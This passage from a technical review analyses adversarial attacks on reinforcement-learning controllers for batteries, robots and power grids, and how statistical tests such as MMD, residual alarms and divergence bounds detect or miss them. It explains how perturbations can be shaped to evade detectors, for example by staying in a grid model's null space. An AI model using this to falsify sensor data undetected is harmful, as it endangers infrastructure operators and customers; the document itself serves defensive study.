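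Real changes in a machine or its surroundings are often gradual too. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) trained robot policies while physical properties such as body mass or ground friction changed over time. Leaving aside a policy that could read the true values of these properties, the trained policies beat the alternatives in every environment when the properties followed cosine, exponential or logarithmic curves, and in four of five when they changed linearly or at random. The results support training against gradual change, but they don't measure the effect of false readings, because the robot's readings stayed accurate.

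### Coupled attacks on safety limits

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied policies that have to earn a reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. The cost rises when, for example, a robot enters a hazardous area or exceeds a speed limit. A simulated ball and a simulated car each had to move around a circle in one task and run between two boundaries in another.

All the attackers had the same ℓ∞ budget. The uncoupled attacker in the table below tried to raise the safety cost, while the coupled one also tried to lower the reward. The standard policy was trained without attacks, the second was trained against the uncoupled attacker, and the third was trained with TCRL, Xu and colleagues' method. The figures are average safety costs over 50 episodes and 10 random seeds.

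| Task | Standard, uncoupled attack | Standard, coupled | Attack-trained, uncoupled | Attack-trained, coupled | TCRL, uncoupled | TCRL, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 76.36 | 75.44 | 8.58 | 25.32 | 15.56 | 3.84 |
| Ball, run | 10.59 | 241.54 | 4.58 | 29.32 | 6.62 | 1.56 |
| Car, circle | 25.58 | 2.72 | 2.74 | 2.80 | 7.58 | 2.38 |
| Car, run | 282 | 30.78 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

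For the policy trained against uncoupled attacks, the coupled attacker tripled the cost in one ball task and raised it sixfold in the other, but made almost no difference with the car. Against the standard policy, it was far more harmful than the uncoupled attacker in one task and much less harmful in both car tasks. (The 282 is the only cost in the original table without decimals, so it may be a misprint.)

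These differences can't all be due to coupling, because the two attackers also had different goals. The coupling limit is also unusual because it grows at each step by a fraction α of the last perturbation's size. With α = 0.1 and full-sized perturbations, it would reach 2ε within 20 steps and stop restricting the attacker.

TCRL had the lowest cost under the coupled attack in every task. Xu and colleagues report that it cut cost by a factor of up to 190.77, but that compares TCRL with a policy trained only on random noise, which had a cost of 34.52 in the car's running task. The policy trained against an attacker had a cost of 0.36 in the same task, twice TCRL's 0.18.

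There is also reason to doubt that the coupled attack was TCRL's worst case. The attacker was trying to lower the reward, yet TCRL earned 6% to 18% more under attack than without one. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the policy's cautious behaviour in normal conditions. The attack may instead have been ineffective against this policy, which would fit with the higher costs TCRL incurred under the uncoupled attack in all four tasks.

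### Keeping forecasts consistent with later measurements

A controller that receives forecasts gets several values for the same hour. In CityLearn, the forecasts for 6 p.m. made 24, 12 and 6 hours ahead should all roughly agree with one another and with the measurement at 6 p.m.

An attack that treats each hour separately has no reason to preserve this agreement. It might lower the noon forecast by ε and then raise the 6 p.m. measurement by ε, which adds up to 2ε to the forecast's error. Broda-Milian measured how much the constrained CityLearn attack worsened the forecasts:

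| Feature | Budget ε | Mean increase in forecast error | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature (°C) | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.6 |
| Relative humidity (percentage points) | 2.7 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Diffuse irradiance (W/m²) | 30.5 | 19.9 | 61.0 |
| Direct irradiance (W/m²) | 28.6 | 18.0 | 57.2 |
| Electricity price ($/kWh) | 0.010 | 0.0065 | 0.02 |

The largest increase in error is 2ε for every feature. As Broda-Milian explains, the mean increase is lower because the attack is about as likely to push the forecast and the measurement in the same direction, which adds no error, as in opposite directions, which adds 2ε. The average is therefore ε, or slightly less because some perturbations are smaller than the budget allows.

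The means for irradiance and price are only about 0.65ε. Most of the gap probably arises because the attacker can raise but not lower irradiance readings at night and prices in off-peak hours. In those hours, the forecast error can grow by at most ε, and random choices would give an average of ε/2. If half the hours averaged ε/2 and the other half ε, the mean for irradiance would be 0.75ε, somewhat above the measured figure.

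A mean increase so close to ε for temperature suggests the original forecasts were almost perfect. If a forecast is already wrong by more than 2ε, a random perturbation is as likely to reduce its error as to increase it. *CityLearn* (2020), an earlier description of the simulator, gives the accuracy of its temperature forecasts as ±0.3 °C at 6 hours, ±0.65 °C at 12 hours and ±1.35 °C at 24 hours. If those figures applied here, an extra error of 0.75 °C would be easy to notice in the 6-hour forecasts but easy to miss in the 24-hour ones.

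Temporal coupling can still leave features inconsistent with one another if it applies to each feature separately. An attacker could hold every temperature forecast 0.8 °C too low and every measurement 0.8 °C too high all year. No change between time steps would look unusual, but the difference between forecasts and measurements would shift by 1.6 °C.

To prevent this, a test can require every reading for the same hour to carry the same perturbation, within some tolerance. If the attacker adds 0.5 °C to the 24-hour forecast for 6 p.m. tomorrow, the later forecasts for 6 p.m. and the measurement itself must also be about 0.5 °C too high. The attacker then chooses one perturbation for each future hour instead of four. This takes more planning than current attacks do, because the attacker must choose the perturbation a day before the measurement arrives.

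A constant offset on the temperature and all its forecasts meets both this condition and the coupling limit. Only the first day would look odd, because some of its forecasts were made before the attack. After that, the defender would need an independent source, such as a second thermometer or a nearby weather station, to notice the error.

The forecasts may come from a weather service while the temperature comes from a sensor on the building. An attacker who controls only one of these can add at most ε to the forecast error, but can't make both sources give the same false value. Broda-Milian suggests treating a marked drop in forecast accuracy as a possible sign of attack if the controller's performance drops at the same time.

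### Limiting changes to actuator commands

An attacker can also change the policy's commands on their way to the motors, valves or battery, instead of changing the readings. The budget then limits a physical action directly. If the policy orders the battery to charge by 25% of its capacity and the attacker may change the command by up to 10 percentage points, the battery charges by between 15% and 35%. A small change to a reading can turn an order to charge into an order to discharge, because the policy may respond strongly to it.

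After an attack on a command, the next charge reading is still true, so the policy can correct the result, and a defender can compare the change in charge with the policy's command. If the attack alters the readings instead, the policy may continue to act on false information about the battery.

*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) compares two budgets for altering commands. The short-sighted attack can change the command by at most b at each step. The look-ahead attack has a total budget B for a window of H steps and can use more of it at the steps that matter most.

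To divide the budget B across a window of steps, the look-ahead attack runs a copy of the simulator to the end of the window and calculates a harmful change for each step. It scales the planned changes down to fit within B and applies only the first. It then subtracts the size of that change from B, shortens the window by one step and plans again. Replanning corrects for errors in the earlier plan, but the attack requires the policy's parameters and an accurate simulator.

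Lee and colleagues give both attacks the same total budget B over H steps by setting the short-sighted attack's per-step budget to b = B/H. With B = 3 and H = 5, the short-sighted attack can change each command by 0.6. The look-ahead attack can vary the size of its changes from step to step. If all the changes in a plan are equally large and each plan must meet an ℓ2 limit across time, replanning at each step produces changes of about 1.34, 0.83, 0.48, 0.25 and 0.10, which also add up to 3.

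In Lunar Lander, a game in which the policy fires a spacecraft's engines to land it, only the look-ahead attack reduced the reward at this budget. With B = 5, both attacks reduced it, but the look-ahead attack did so much more. Spreading the same budget over ten steps usually weakened the attack. The look-ahead attack was also generally stronger on a two-legged walker and three MuJoCo robots, although each comparison used only ten episodes.

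With an ℓ1 limit across time, the attack concentrated its budget in a few strong bursts, and the lander often had time to restart its engines and recover. With an ℓ2 limit, the attack continued throughout the episode, which made recovery harder. In one case, it made the lander take off again after touching down and hover, wasting fuel until the episode ended.

Liang and colleagues also applied their coupling limit to attacks on actions. On the humanoid, GRAD outperformed the other methods by 17% under ordinary action attacks and by 40% under coupled ones, so the other policies again performed relatively badly under gradual changes.

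Lee and colleagues say their budget may represent the energy needed to influence an actuator or how hard the attack is to notice. A total budget suits the energy interpretation better. Lunar Lander's commands run from −1 to 1, so a change of 1.34 to one engine's command is two thirds of its range, and an operator could easily notice it. Lee and colleagues leave detectability to future work.

The same distinction applies to readings. A daily budget of 4.8 degree-hours would let an attacker shift the thermometer by 0.8 °C for six hours or by 0.2 °C all day. It would also allow six separate one-hour spikes of 0.8 °C, which a coupling limit of 0.1 °C per hour would forbid.

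## What do statistical tests detect, and what do they miss?

A defender normally sees only the altered readings, so they can't find the perturbation by subtracting the true ones. One common alternative is to test whether new readings follow the same distribution as recorded past readings. Another, if the system has redundant sensors such as three ammeters at a junction, is to test whether their readings are consistent with each other. Both tests miss some perturbations that are not small in physical units.

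### How the maximum mean discrepancy works

Broda-Milian and colleagues tested the battery controller's altered readings with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The test compares a function's average over the clean readings with its average over the suspect ones, and the MMD is the largest difference that any function in a chosen family can produce. For example, the difference in average temperature shows a shift in the mean, while the difference in average squared temperature can also reveal a change in spread.

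Nobody has to search through the functions, because the answer follows from a kernel, a formula that scores how alike two observations are. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical observations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives the resulting formula:

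MMD² = (average k within the clean set) + (average k within the suspect set) − 2 × (average k between the sets)

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages differ only by chance, and the result is close to zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, so enough data will reveal any difference. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the usual estimate, which omits each observation's comparison with itself.

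Suppose a thermometer's clean readings are 14 and 15 °C and its suspect readings are 17 and 18 °C. With σ = 1 °C, the average kernel value is 0.61 within each set and 0.04 between them, so MMD² is about 1.13. With σ = 10 °C, MMD² is only 0.08, because every pair of readings has a kernel value close to 1. A common rule sets σ to the median distance between observations.

The MMD also needs a threshold. A permutation test pools the two sets, then repeatedly shuffles them into two new sets and recalculates the MMD. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original. A bootstrap test is similar but draws from the pool with replacement. According to *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020), the bootstrap test is the preferred choice in many applications when the sets differ in size, although it takes a lot of computation.

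### An earlier dispute about images

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, proposed using the MMD test to detect attacks on classifiers. They argued that a classifier works well on inputs that resemble its training data, so inputs that fool it must come from a different distribution. In their experiments with handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data, the test detected sets of about 50 altered inputs with high confidence, but it could not identify which inputs in a set were altered.

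The argument shows that a difference exists, but not how many inputs a test needs to find it. Carlini and Wagner replied in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) with an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The MMD test did not flag a set of 100 altered digits. On CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, it failed even with all 10,000 test images. The attack was not designed to evade the test. Grosse and colleagues accept in a footnote that attacks of this kind defeat their approach, though they say these attacks need more computation.

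The results are compatible because the attacks changed the images by different amounts. A single-step attack that changes all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25 produces an image up to 7 away from the original in ℓ2 distance. Carlini and Wagner's altered digits were about 2 away on average. A Gaussian kernel with a wide bandwidth is barely sensitive to the smaller change.

Carlini and Wagner also found that a different detector, based on principal components, worked on digits only because of their borders. The border pixels of a normal digit are almost always exactly zero, and the attack made them slightly positive. The detector failed on the photographs, which have no such border. The battery controller's sunlight input is likewise zero at midnight, but that zero has a physical cause, so a defender can rely on it.

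*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) later attributed the test's earlier failures to how researchers had used it, with a plain Gaussian kernel, an untuned bandwidth and samples that were not independent. It proposed a kernel built on a neural network and a bootstrap suited to dependent data. Broda-Milian and colleagues kept the Gaussian kernel and used the test as a minimum standard, because an attack that even this test flags is easy to detect.

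### Finding two clean samples in a seasonal year

Before judging an attack, a tester needs to know the MMD between two sets of clean data. For independent images, two randomly drawn sets are enough. But the CityLearn data are 8,760 consecutive hours, and Broda-Milian found that most ways of dividing a clean year produced two sets that differed significantly on the test.

Comparisons between consecutive months, weeks and days all tended to give p-values below 0.05. January and February weather do have different distributions, but a test that rejects whenever the season changes is useless for finding attacks. Shuffling makes the problem worse. As *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains, a permutation test assumes that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Hourly weather comes in warm and cold spells, and shuffling breaks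 these up, so two real weeks differ more than two shuffled ones.

Even splitting the data into odd and even hours failed. This may be partly because the electricity price has a five-hour evening peak, so one set contains three peak hours and the other contains two. The features that encode the hour also take different values in the two sets.

Broda-Milian put 12 randomly chosen hours from each day in one set and the other 12 in a second set, because rerunning the simulator would have replayed the same weather and produced the same policy responses. Both sets then covered every day of the year equally, and the test no longer separated them. Repeating the split 100 times gave 100 comparisons of clean data. An attack passed if its MMD was no higher than the highest MMD from these comparisons and its p-value was within their range of p-values.

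### What the test found in CityLearn

The table shows the results, each based on 10,000 bootstrap samples. Some attacks targeted a policy that can choose any charging rate, and others a policy limited to 20 fixed actions. A reversal attack, like the constrained CityLearn attack, is designed to make the policy charge when it would have discharged, and vice versa. A toggle attack is designed to make it charge in one hour and discharge in the next. The remaining attacks are designed to cause any change of action.

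| Policy | Attack | Features left unchanged | MMD (× 10⁻⁴) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rate | Reversal, ε = 0.05 | None | 5.4 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Any rate | Reversal, ε = 0.05 | Time | 3.8 | 0.0047 |
| Any rate | Reversal, ε = 0.03 | Time | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Any rate | Toggle, ε = 0.03 | Time | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Any rate | Constrained CityLearn attack, ε = 0.03 | Time, solar output | 2.3 | 0.39 |
| Any rate | Toggle, same constraints | Time, solar output | 2.1 | 0.57 |
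| 20 actions | Reversal, ε = 0.1 | Time | 11 | 0 |
| 20 actions | Reversal, ε = 0.05 | Time | 9.1 | 0.02 |
| 20 actions | Reversal, ε = 0.03, projected gradient | Time, solar output, net consumption | 1.7 | 0.98 |
| 20 actions | Reversal, ε = 0.03, conjugate gradient | Time, solar output, net consumption | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| 20 actions | Any change, variable ε | Time | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 20 actions | Smallest change found | Time | 6.0 | 0 |
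| 20 actions | Smallest change found, battery charge excluded | Time | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For the policy that can choose any rate, the test flagged both attacks with ε = 0.05 and none with ε = 0.03. The constrained attack had a p-value of 0.39. About 18% of the clean comparisons had lower p-values, so this one was not unusual.

A p-value of 10⁻⁵ can't be a share of 10,000 bootstrap samples, so it may be an average over repeated tests. A p-value of 0 means only that no sample reached the observed value. The two reversal attacks with p = 0.98 have very different MMDs, which suggests a copying error. The p-value for the smallest-change attack rose from 0 to 1 when Broda-Milian excluded battery charge, so the test had detected the attack only because of that feature.

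The results for the less constrained attacks are more worrying. With ε = 0.03 and only the time features protected, an attacker can still add the impossible 26.4 kWh to the solar reading, yet the MMD test gave p = 1.0. The change is only 0.03 in normalised units, and the kernel measures distance across all the features together. A simple upper limit on the solar reading would catch this change.

A rough calculation shows that the kernel is barely sensitive to the constrained attack. The attack can move 23 features by 0.03 each, an ℓ2 distance of 0.14. By comparison, two typical observations from the year are about 2 apart if the features have standard deviations of about 0.25. With σ = 2, the kernel similarity between an observation and its altered version is 99.7%.

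### Why the clean baseline is too forgiving

The constrained attack had a lower MMD than any of the clean comparisons. Taken literally, this would mean the false readings resembled the true ones more closely than true readings resemble each other.

Two halves of a clean year contain different hours, so they differ by chance. The attacked year contains the same hours as the clean year, each with a small perturbation. The full years also have 8,760 observations each, compared with 4,380 in each clean half, which further reduces chance differences. A low MMD relative to the clean-half baseline is therefore weak evidence that an attack is hard to detect.

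The tester has the matching clean data, so subtracting the clean version of each hour from the attacked one would reveal the attack immediately. The MMD test is less sensitive because it ignores which readings belong together, and its shuffles include chance variation that isn't present in the comparison. Broda-Milian and colleagues describe the test as the best case for the defender, but that is true only of the data it uses.

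### The same attack in the step changes

When Broda-Milian ran the test on step changes instead of readings, it clearly detected the constrained attack, with an MMD of 3.5 × 10⁻³ and a p-value of 0. The MMD for the readings was one-fifteenth as large, although the two values aren't strictly comparable because the data have different spreads.

The results differ because a test on readings depends only on the spread of the temperatures, not their order. Shuffling the year's readings wouldn't change its result, so it can't detect a temperature that jumps up and down too often. Suppose the normalised temperature has a standard deviation of 0.15 over the year. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.03 raises the variance by 4%. The mean squared change between consecutive readings is about 0.0015 without an attack, and two independent perturbations add 0.0018, which more than doubles it. The attack's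 perturbations are less random than this, so the true effect is smaller, but still large enough for a test on these changes to detect.

This result also weakens the claim, made in both the thesis and the paper, that an attack with a low MMD under ideal conditions is unlikely to be detected statistically. MMD detected the same attack when the tester computed it on different inputs, so an attack that passes the test on one quantity may still be detected on another.

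A test on the changes between consecutive readings misses a constant offset, because the offset cancels out when one reading is subtracted from the next. A test on the readings themselves is more likely to detect it, because the offset shifts their mean. A defender needs both tests, since each can detect attacks that the other misses.

### What changes outside the simulator

In practice, a defender has to compare this year's readings with last year's, which can differ for harmless reasons. Broda-Milian mentions new electric cars and shifts in the local weather. If this year is 1 °C warmer, the temperature readings differ by more than the attack's whole budget, and a sensitive test will flag them. Changes between consecutive readings may be a steadier benchmark, since they stay the same if the whole year is uniformly warmer.

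The test is also applied to a whole year of readings at once. If an attack affects only a fraction *a* of them, the suspect set is a mixture of clean and attacked readings, so its MMD from clean data is multiplied by *a* and MMD² by *a*². Attacking one day of the year therefore reduces MMD² by a factor of about 133,000 compared with an attack on every day. A defender can test shorter periods, but results from 24 hourly readings vary much more by chance than results from 8,760.

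### Residual tests in power grids

Power-grid operators have long checked measurements against physical equations, which doesn't require a typical year for comparison. A control centre can't measure everything about the grid, so it estimates the grid's state, mainly the voltage at each junction, from a larger number of measurements. In the simplified linear model,

z = Hx + e

where x is the state, z the measurements, e the sensor noise and H a matrix that depends on how the lines connect. The estimate x̂ is the state whose predicted measurements Hx̂ fit best, with more weight on the more accurate sensors. The residual, z − Hx̂, is what the best-fitting state can't explain.

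The standard alarm divides each entry of the residual by that sensor's noise level, squares the results and adds them up. With m measurements, n unknowns and no attack, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. If the operator sets the threshold at the 95th percentile, 5% of normal sets of measurements will trigger the alarm.

In the earlier example with three ammeters, current 1 splits into currents 2 and 3. Three measurements of two unknowns leave one degree of freedom, so the 5% threshold is 3.84. Suppose the true currents are 10, 6 and 4 A, and each meter has a noise level of 0.1 A. Readings of 10.5, 5.5 and 4.5 A are out of balance by 0.5 A. The best fit spreads this error equally over the three meters, and the total is 0.5² / (3 × 0.1²) = 8.3, which sets off the alarm. Readings of 10.25, 5.75 and 4.5 A are also wrong, but they balance exactly, so the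 total is 0 and the test misses the errors.

The algebra is the same for a grid of any size. The residual equals Sz, where S is a matrix that removes everything the model can explain, so SH = 0. If the perturbation has the form Hc for some change of state c, then

S(z + Hc) = Sz + SHc = Sz

The estimated state moves by c, but the residual and the alarm's total do not change. This holds for a perturbation of any size. Lowering the threshold would increase false alarms without adding any information about c.

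### Recent work on the blind spot

Real grids carry alternating current, which makes the equations nonlinear, so the physically valid measurements form a curved surface instead of a flat one. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that the residual total still measures the squared distance to this surface, adjusted for each sensor's noise. Any detector that relies on that distance will therefore miss false measurements that stay close to the surface.

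The tests used simulated grids with 14 to 200 junctions. The false data came from a model trained on past measurements, without the grid's line parameters. The table shows how often two detectors, each set to pass 95% of normal data, also passed the false data.

| Size of perturbation, relative to the standard one | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the chi-squared test (%) | 97.0 | 96.3 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
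| Passed a learned detector (%) | 98.4 | 97.8 | 96.9 | 95.7 | 94.6 |

At the standard perturbation size, the chi-squared alarm went off for false measurements about as often as expected for normal ones, which is 5% of the time. At three times that size, it went off 7.6% of the time. The learned detector, which relies on reconstruction error, did slightly worse. The chi-squared test was more useful when the attacker could alter only some of the meters, and the attack's success dropped sharply when that number fell below a critical level.

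*Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that doesn't require H. It uses past measurements to find the directions in which normal data hardly vary. For the ammeters, that direction is the imbalance between current 1 and the other two. The detector raises an alarm if a new measurement has an unusually large component in those directions.

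The method rescales each complete set of measurements by a single number. Standardising each sensor separately would distort physical relations such as the balance between ammeter readings, as it does in the search for an attack. A detector could still learn reweighted versions of these relations, so the information wouldn't be lost.

In simulations, an attack moved the estimated state by more than 5% while the ordinary residual stayed near 5 × 10⁻⁵. The new detector responded clearly on grids with 14, 30, 57 and 118 junctions. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, failed on all four. Two neural networks that analyse sequences did well on the smallest grid but raised false alarms on larger ones.

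Li and colleagues report that their detector works up to a noise level of about 0.01 per unit, or 1% of the grid's reference value, which is typical of the sensors they consider. When noise exceeded about 0.08 per unit, an attacker could shift the state by 5% undetected. Missing sensors also reduced the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect detector. On the smallest grid, losing fewer than six sensors lowered the F1 score by less than 0.2, and losing ten lowered it to just under 0.71.

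This detector still can't detect a perturbation that fits the true grid model exactly, because such a perturbation has no component in the directions it monitors. Li and colleagues show that an attacker who learns the model from noisy data will get it slightly wrong, which leaves a trace proportional to the noise and to the size of the attack. The trace shrinks with the square root of the number of past measurements, so four times as much data halves it. The detector relies on this error, so it would find little if the attacker had a very accurate model.

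Residual tests also need redundant measurements. A controller can use a house's energy balance to check the electricity readings against one another, but the house usually has only one outdoor thermometer, and no equation gives the outdoor temperature from the other readings.

### A limit on every detector

The MMD and the residual each measure one kind of difference. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead define detectability by everything the controller experiences, meaning its trajectory of observations and actions. Let P be the probability of a trajectory without an attack and Q its probability under attack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

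D = the average of ln(P/Q) over clean trajectories

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. A standard result in information theory then limits every possible detector. If α is the false-alarm rate and β is the share of attacks missed,

α ln(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α) / β) ≤ D

When D is zero, the inequality forces 1 − β to equal α. Even a sophisticated detector is then useless, because it raises the alarm equally often with and without an attack.

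In the two-state example from the start of this reference, the system begins in state 1 a third of the time, and a crude attacker always reports the wrong state. The divergence is (ln 2)/3, or about 0.23, per episode, and it adds up over independent episodes. A detector with 3% false alarms that catches 90% of attacks needs a total divergence of at least 2.10, so it needs at least ten episodes. The subtler attacker leaves the frequencies unchanged, so the divergence is zero and more episodes would not help.

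A larger divergence shows that a good detector may exist, but not that a particular test will detect the attack. Suppose a sunlight sensor always reads zero at midnight, and an attack makes it read above zero on half of all nights, independently. The divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 per night. An alarm that responds to any reading above zero at midnight would never give a false alarm, and after seven nights it would miss only 1 attack in 128. An MMD test with a wide kernel could easily miss the same attack.

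The bound also clarifies the CityLearn results. The p-value of 0.39 for the readings doesn't mean that the divergence was small, and the result for the step changes indicates that it was not small over a year. Calculating the divergence is difficult because it requires the probability of whole sequences under both conditions, so Franzmeyer and colleagues estimate it from samples.

They also tested a detector on four simulated control tasks, including CartPole and Hopper. The detector learned from normal trajectories, accumulated evidence over time and had a false-alarm rate of 3%. It caught conventional attacks almost every time, but seldom caught attacks designed to keep the divergence low. Ten people also watched videos of two of the tasks. They readily identified the conventional attacks as suspicious, but their judgements of low-divergence attacks did not differ significantly from their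 judgements of normal videos. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Attacks with low divergence exploit the system's natural randomness. If a controller orders a battery to charge by 25% and can predict the result to within 1%, normal operation will rarely produce a reading outside that margin, so a false one is easier to detect. Tomorrow's cloud cover is much less predictable, so an attacker can change its reported value by more. The bound applies only to detectors that use the controller's observations and actions. A second thermometer on a separate connection adds information that the trajectory doesn't contain, and can expose an attack whose divergence is zero.

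## How much damage can a plausible attack still do?

In CityLearn, the limits that keep false readings believable remove most of the attack's harm. The remaining harm is still enough to cancel much of a battery controller's savings.

Lower CityLearn scores are better, and a score of 1 matches the baseline of a house with no battery or controller. Broda-Milian trained a policy with 20 fixed actions that has an electricity score of 0.88, so the house draws 12% less from the grid than the baseline. Two other scores use the same baseline. The daily peak score averages each day's highest hourly consumption, and the ramping score adds up the changes in net consumption from one hour to the next.

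### Changing the action is easy, causing harm is harder

The table shows the 20-action policy's scores under four attacks that use its parameters. None of them has the full set of plausibility constraints.

| Attack | Electricity | Daily peak | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Any change of action, variable ε | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Any change of action, smallest perturbation found | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
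| Reversal of charging and discharging, ε = 0.05 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.52 |
| Worst action in every hour | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |

The first attack changed about 99% of the policy's choices and the second changed all of them, but the house's consumption hardly rose. The false readings typically moved the choice by two or three steps on the 20-action scale, or roughly 20% to 30% of the battery's capacity. They turned charging into discharging, or the reverse, in only 6% to 8% of hours. A battery that charges too little in one hour can usually make up the shortfall in the next.

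Timing the attack carefully didn't help either. Broda-Milian found that attacking only the half of the hours to which the policy assigned the highest value did no more harm than attacking a random half. The simulated house has no moments like those in the video game Pong, when a single wrong move loses the point.

For the last attack in the table, Broda-Milian trained a second policy to earn the lowest possible reward, then searched for readings that made the victim policy take the same actions. As a result, the battery swung between heavy charging and heavy discharging.

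The score counts imports from the grid but ignores exports, so a score of 3.27 doesn't mean that the house wasted all the extra electricity it imported. Suppose a house uses 1 kWh every hour, and its battery takes in 4 kWh in one hour and returns 4 kWh in the next. The house imports 5 kWh and then exports 3 kWh. Its score for the two hours is 5/2 = 2.5, even if the battery loses nothing. The charging still burdens the grid, which has to supply 5 kWh in the first hour.

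This attack was also obvious. The largest change to any feature averaged 0.29 in normalised units and reached 0.8, which would be 7.7 °C and 21 °C on the outdoor thermometer. Broda-Milian tried to shrink the changes by retuning the search, attacking policies with less training, and imitating a policy closer to the victim's own. Against a policy with a tenth of the training, the changes were still two thirds as large.

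### What the constraints cost the attacker

The reversal attack is a compromise between these extremes, because any action in the wrong direction counts as a success, not just the worst one. It was much more effective against a policy that can choose any charging rate, which Broda-Milian and colleagues trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous actions. With ε = 0.05 on every feature, the attack reversed 95.7% of this policy's decisions and raised its electricity score to 1.24, which is worse than the house would have scored without the battery.

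The looser attack could still report impossible values, such as negative sunlight. The constrained CityLearn attack, with ε = 0.03 and its exceptions, added 0.085 to the SAC policy's score. The clean scores of the SAC and 20-action policies were close, so the looser attack must have added about 0.36. Together, the tighter budget and the constraints removed roughly three quarters of the harm. Keeping values between 0 and 1 cut the regret by over a third, more than either protecting the solar reading or correcting the budget for net consumption. Without this limit, the attack would have added at least 0.13.

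The next table gives the regret from the constrained attack for three policies. Two were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another standard algorithm.

| Policy | Electricity | Daily peak | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 20 actions | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.142 |
| PPO, any charging rate | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.156 |
| SAC, any charging rate | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.123 |

Suppose a house would draw 5,000 kWh a year without a battery, and that each policy normally saves 12% of this, or 600 kWh. The attack would reduce the savings by 125 kWh for the 20-action policy, 425 kWh for the SAC policy and 520 kWh for the continuous PPO policy. All three would still be better than no controller, but the SAC and continuous PPO policies would lose most of their savings.

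Broda-Milian reports that the constrained attack never pushed the scores for electricity, cost or daily peaks above 1. This is hard to reconcile with the SAC policy's regret of 0.273 for daily peaks. For both to be true, the SAC policy's clean score would have to be below 0.73, whereas the 20-action policy's is 0.89. Daily peaks may therefore be the one measure on which a fairly plausible attack made the battery worse than having no battery.

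These figures may understate the damage possible within the same limits, because the search was basic and started only from the true readings. Broda-Milian lists several improvements that might find more damaging perturbations. But the attack is also less plausible than it could be, because it adds sunlight at midnight and makes the temperature jump enough for a test on step changes to detect it. An attacker who had to avoid both would have fewer options, and the CityLearn experiments don't measure how much damage they could still do.

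### Why a fixed set of actions helped

The 20-action policy lost about a quarter as much electricity to the constrained attack as the continuous PPO policy did. The 20-action policy scores each action and takes the one with the highest score, so a perturbation has no effect unless it changes which action scores highest. The constrained attack changed the chosen action in 39% of hours. A continuous policy's output can shift a little with any change to its input, and these shifts can add up to a reversal. Under the looser attack with ε = 0.05, the SAC policy's average action moved about four times as far as the 20-action policy's.

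The SAC policy and the 20-action PPO policy were trained with different algorithms, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the actions. The continuous PPO policy was meant to isolate it, but needed 80 times as many training episodes and a different reward function to reach a similar electricity score, so the two PPO policies also differ in more than their actions. The search may also be less effective against a policy with fixed actions, since it has to use a different loss. The 20-action policy's advantage also doesn't extend to every score, because the SAC policy had lower ramping regret.

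I would expect the benefit to depend on what the actions do.

With 20 finely graded charging rates, an attack that shifts the battery policy to a neighbouring rate does little damage, because that rate is nearly as good. A water heater is either on or off, so Broda-Milian expects that nearly every changed decision there would affect consumption. Without an attack, the 20-action battery policy performed about as well as the SAC policy, so the protection sacrificed almost no performance.

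All of these results come from one house and one year of recorded weather. An increase of 3% to 10% in one house's consumption mainly affects its owner. Broda-Milian notes that even 5% across many customers could contribute to outages when the grid is already strained, but CityLearn can't test this because its simulated grid has unlimited capacity. It also uses fixed historical prices, so an attack can't drive up the price of electricity.

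### Attacks without the policy's parameters

Broda-Milian and colleagues also measured how large ε had to be before their black-box attack, which uses a stand-in network, raised the electricity score to 1 and eliminated the controller's saving.

The 20-action policy lost its advantage at an ε of about 0.13, which is equivalent to 3.5 °C in the temperature reading, 0.9 kWh in the household load and 13 percentage points in the battery's charge. The SAC policy lost its advantage at about 0.06, or 1.6 °C, 0.4 kWh and 6 percentage points, and the continuous PPO policy at about 0.05. The paper attributes this last figure to the discrete policy, but the context shows that this is a mistake. At ε = 0.05, the 20-action policy's regret was only 0.03.

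Broda-Milian and colleagues conclude that attacks with ε above 0.03 are statistically detectable in CityLearn. The black-box attack on the 20-action policy needs more than four times that budget, which is reassuring. The margin is much smaller for the continuous policies, at about twice the threshold or less. The threshold is also approximate, because it comes from tests of other attacks, mostly at 0.03 and 0.05.

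The black-box attacker also seems to have had the same ε on every feature, including the two that CityLearn scales wrongly. With ε = 0.13, the attacker could change the hourly solar reading by 114 kWh, although the panels never produce more than about 3.5 kWh. An attacker restricted to believable solar readings would probably do less harm, or need a still larger ε on the other features to do the same harm.

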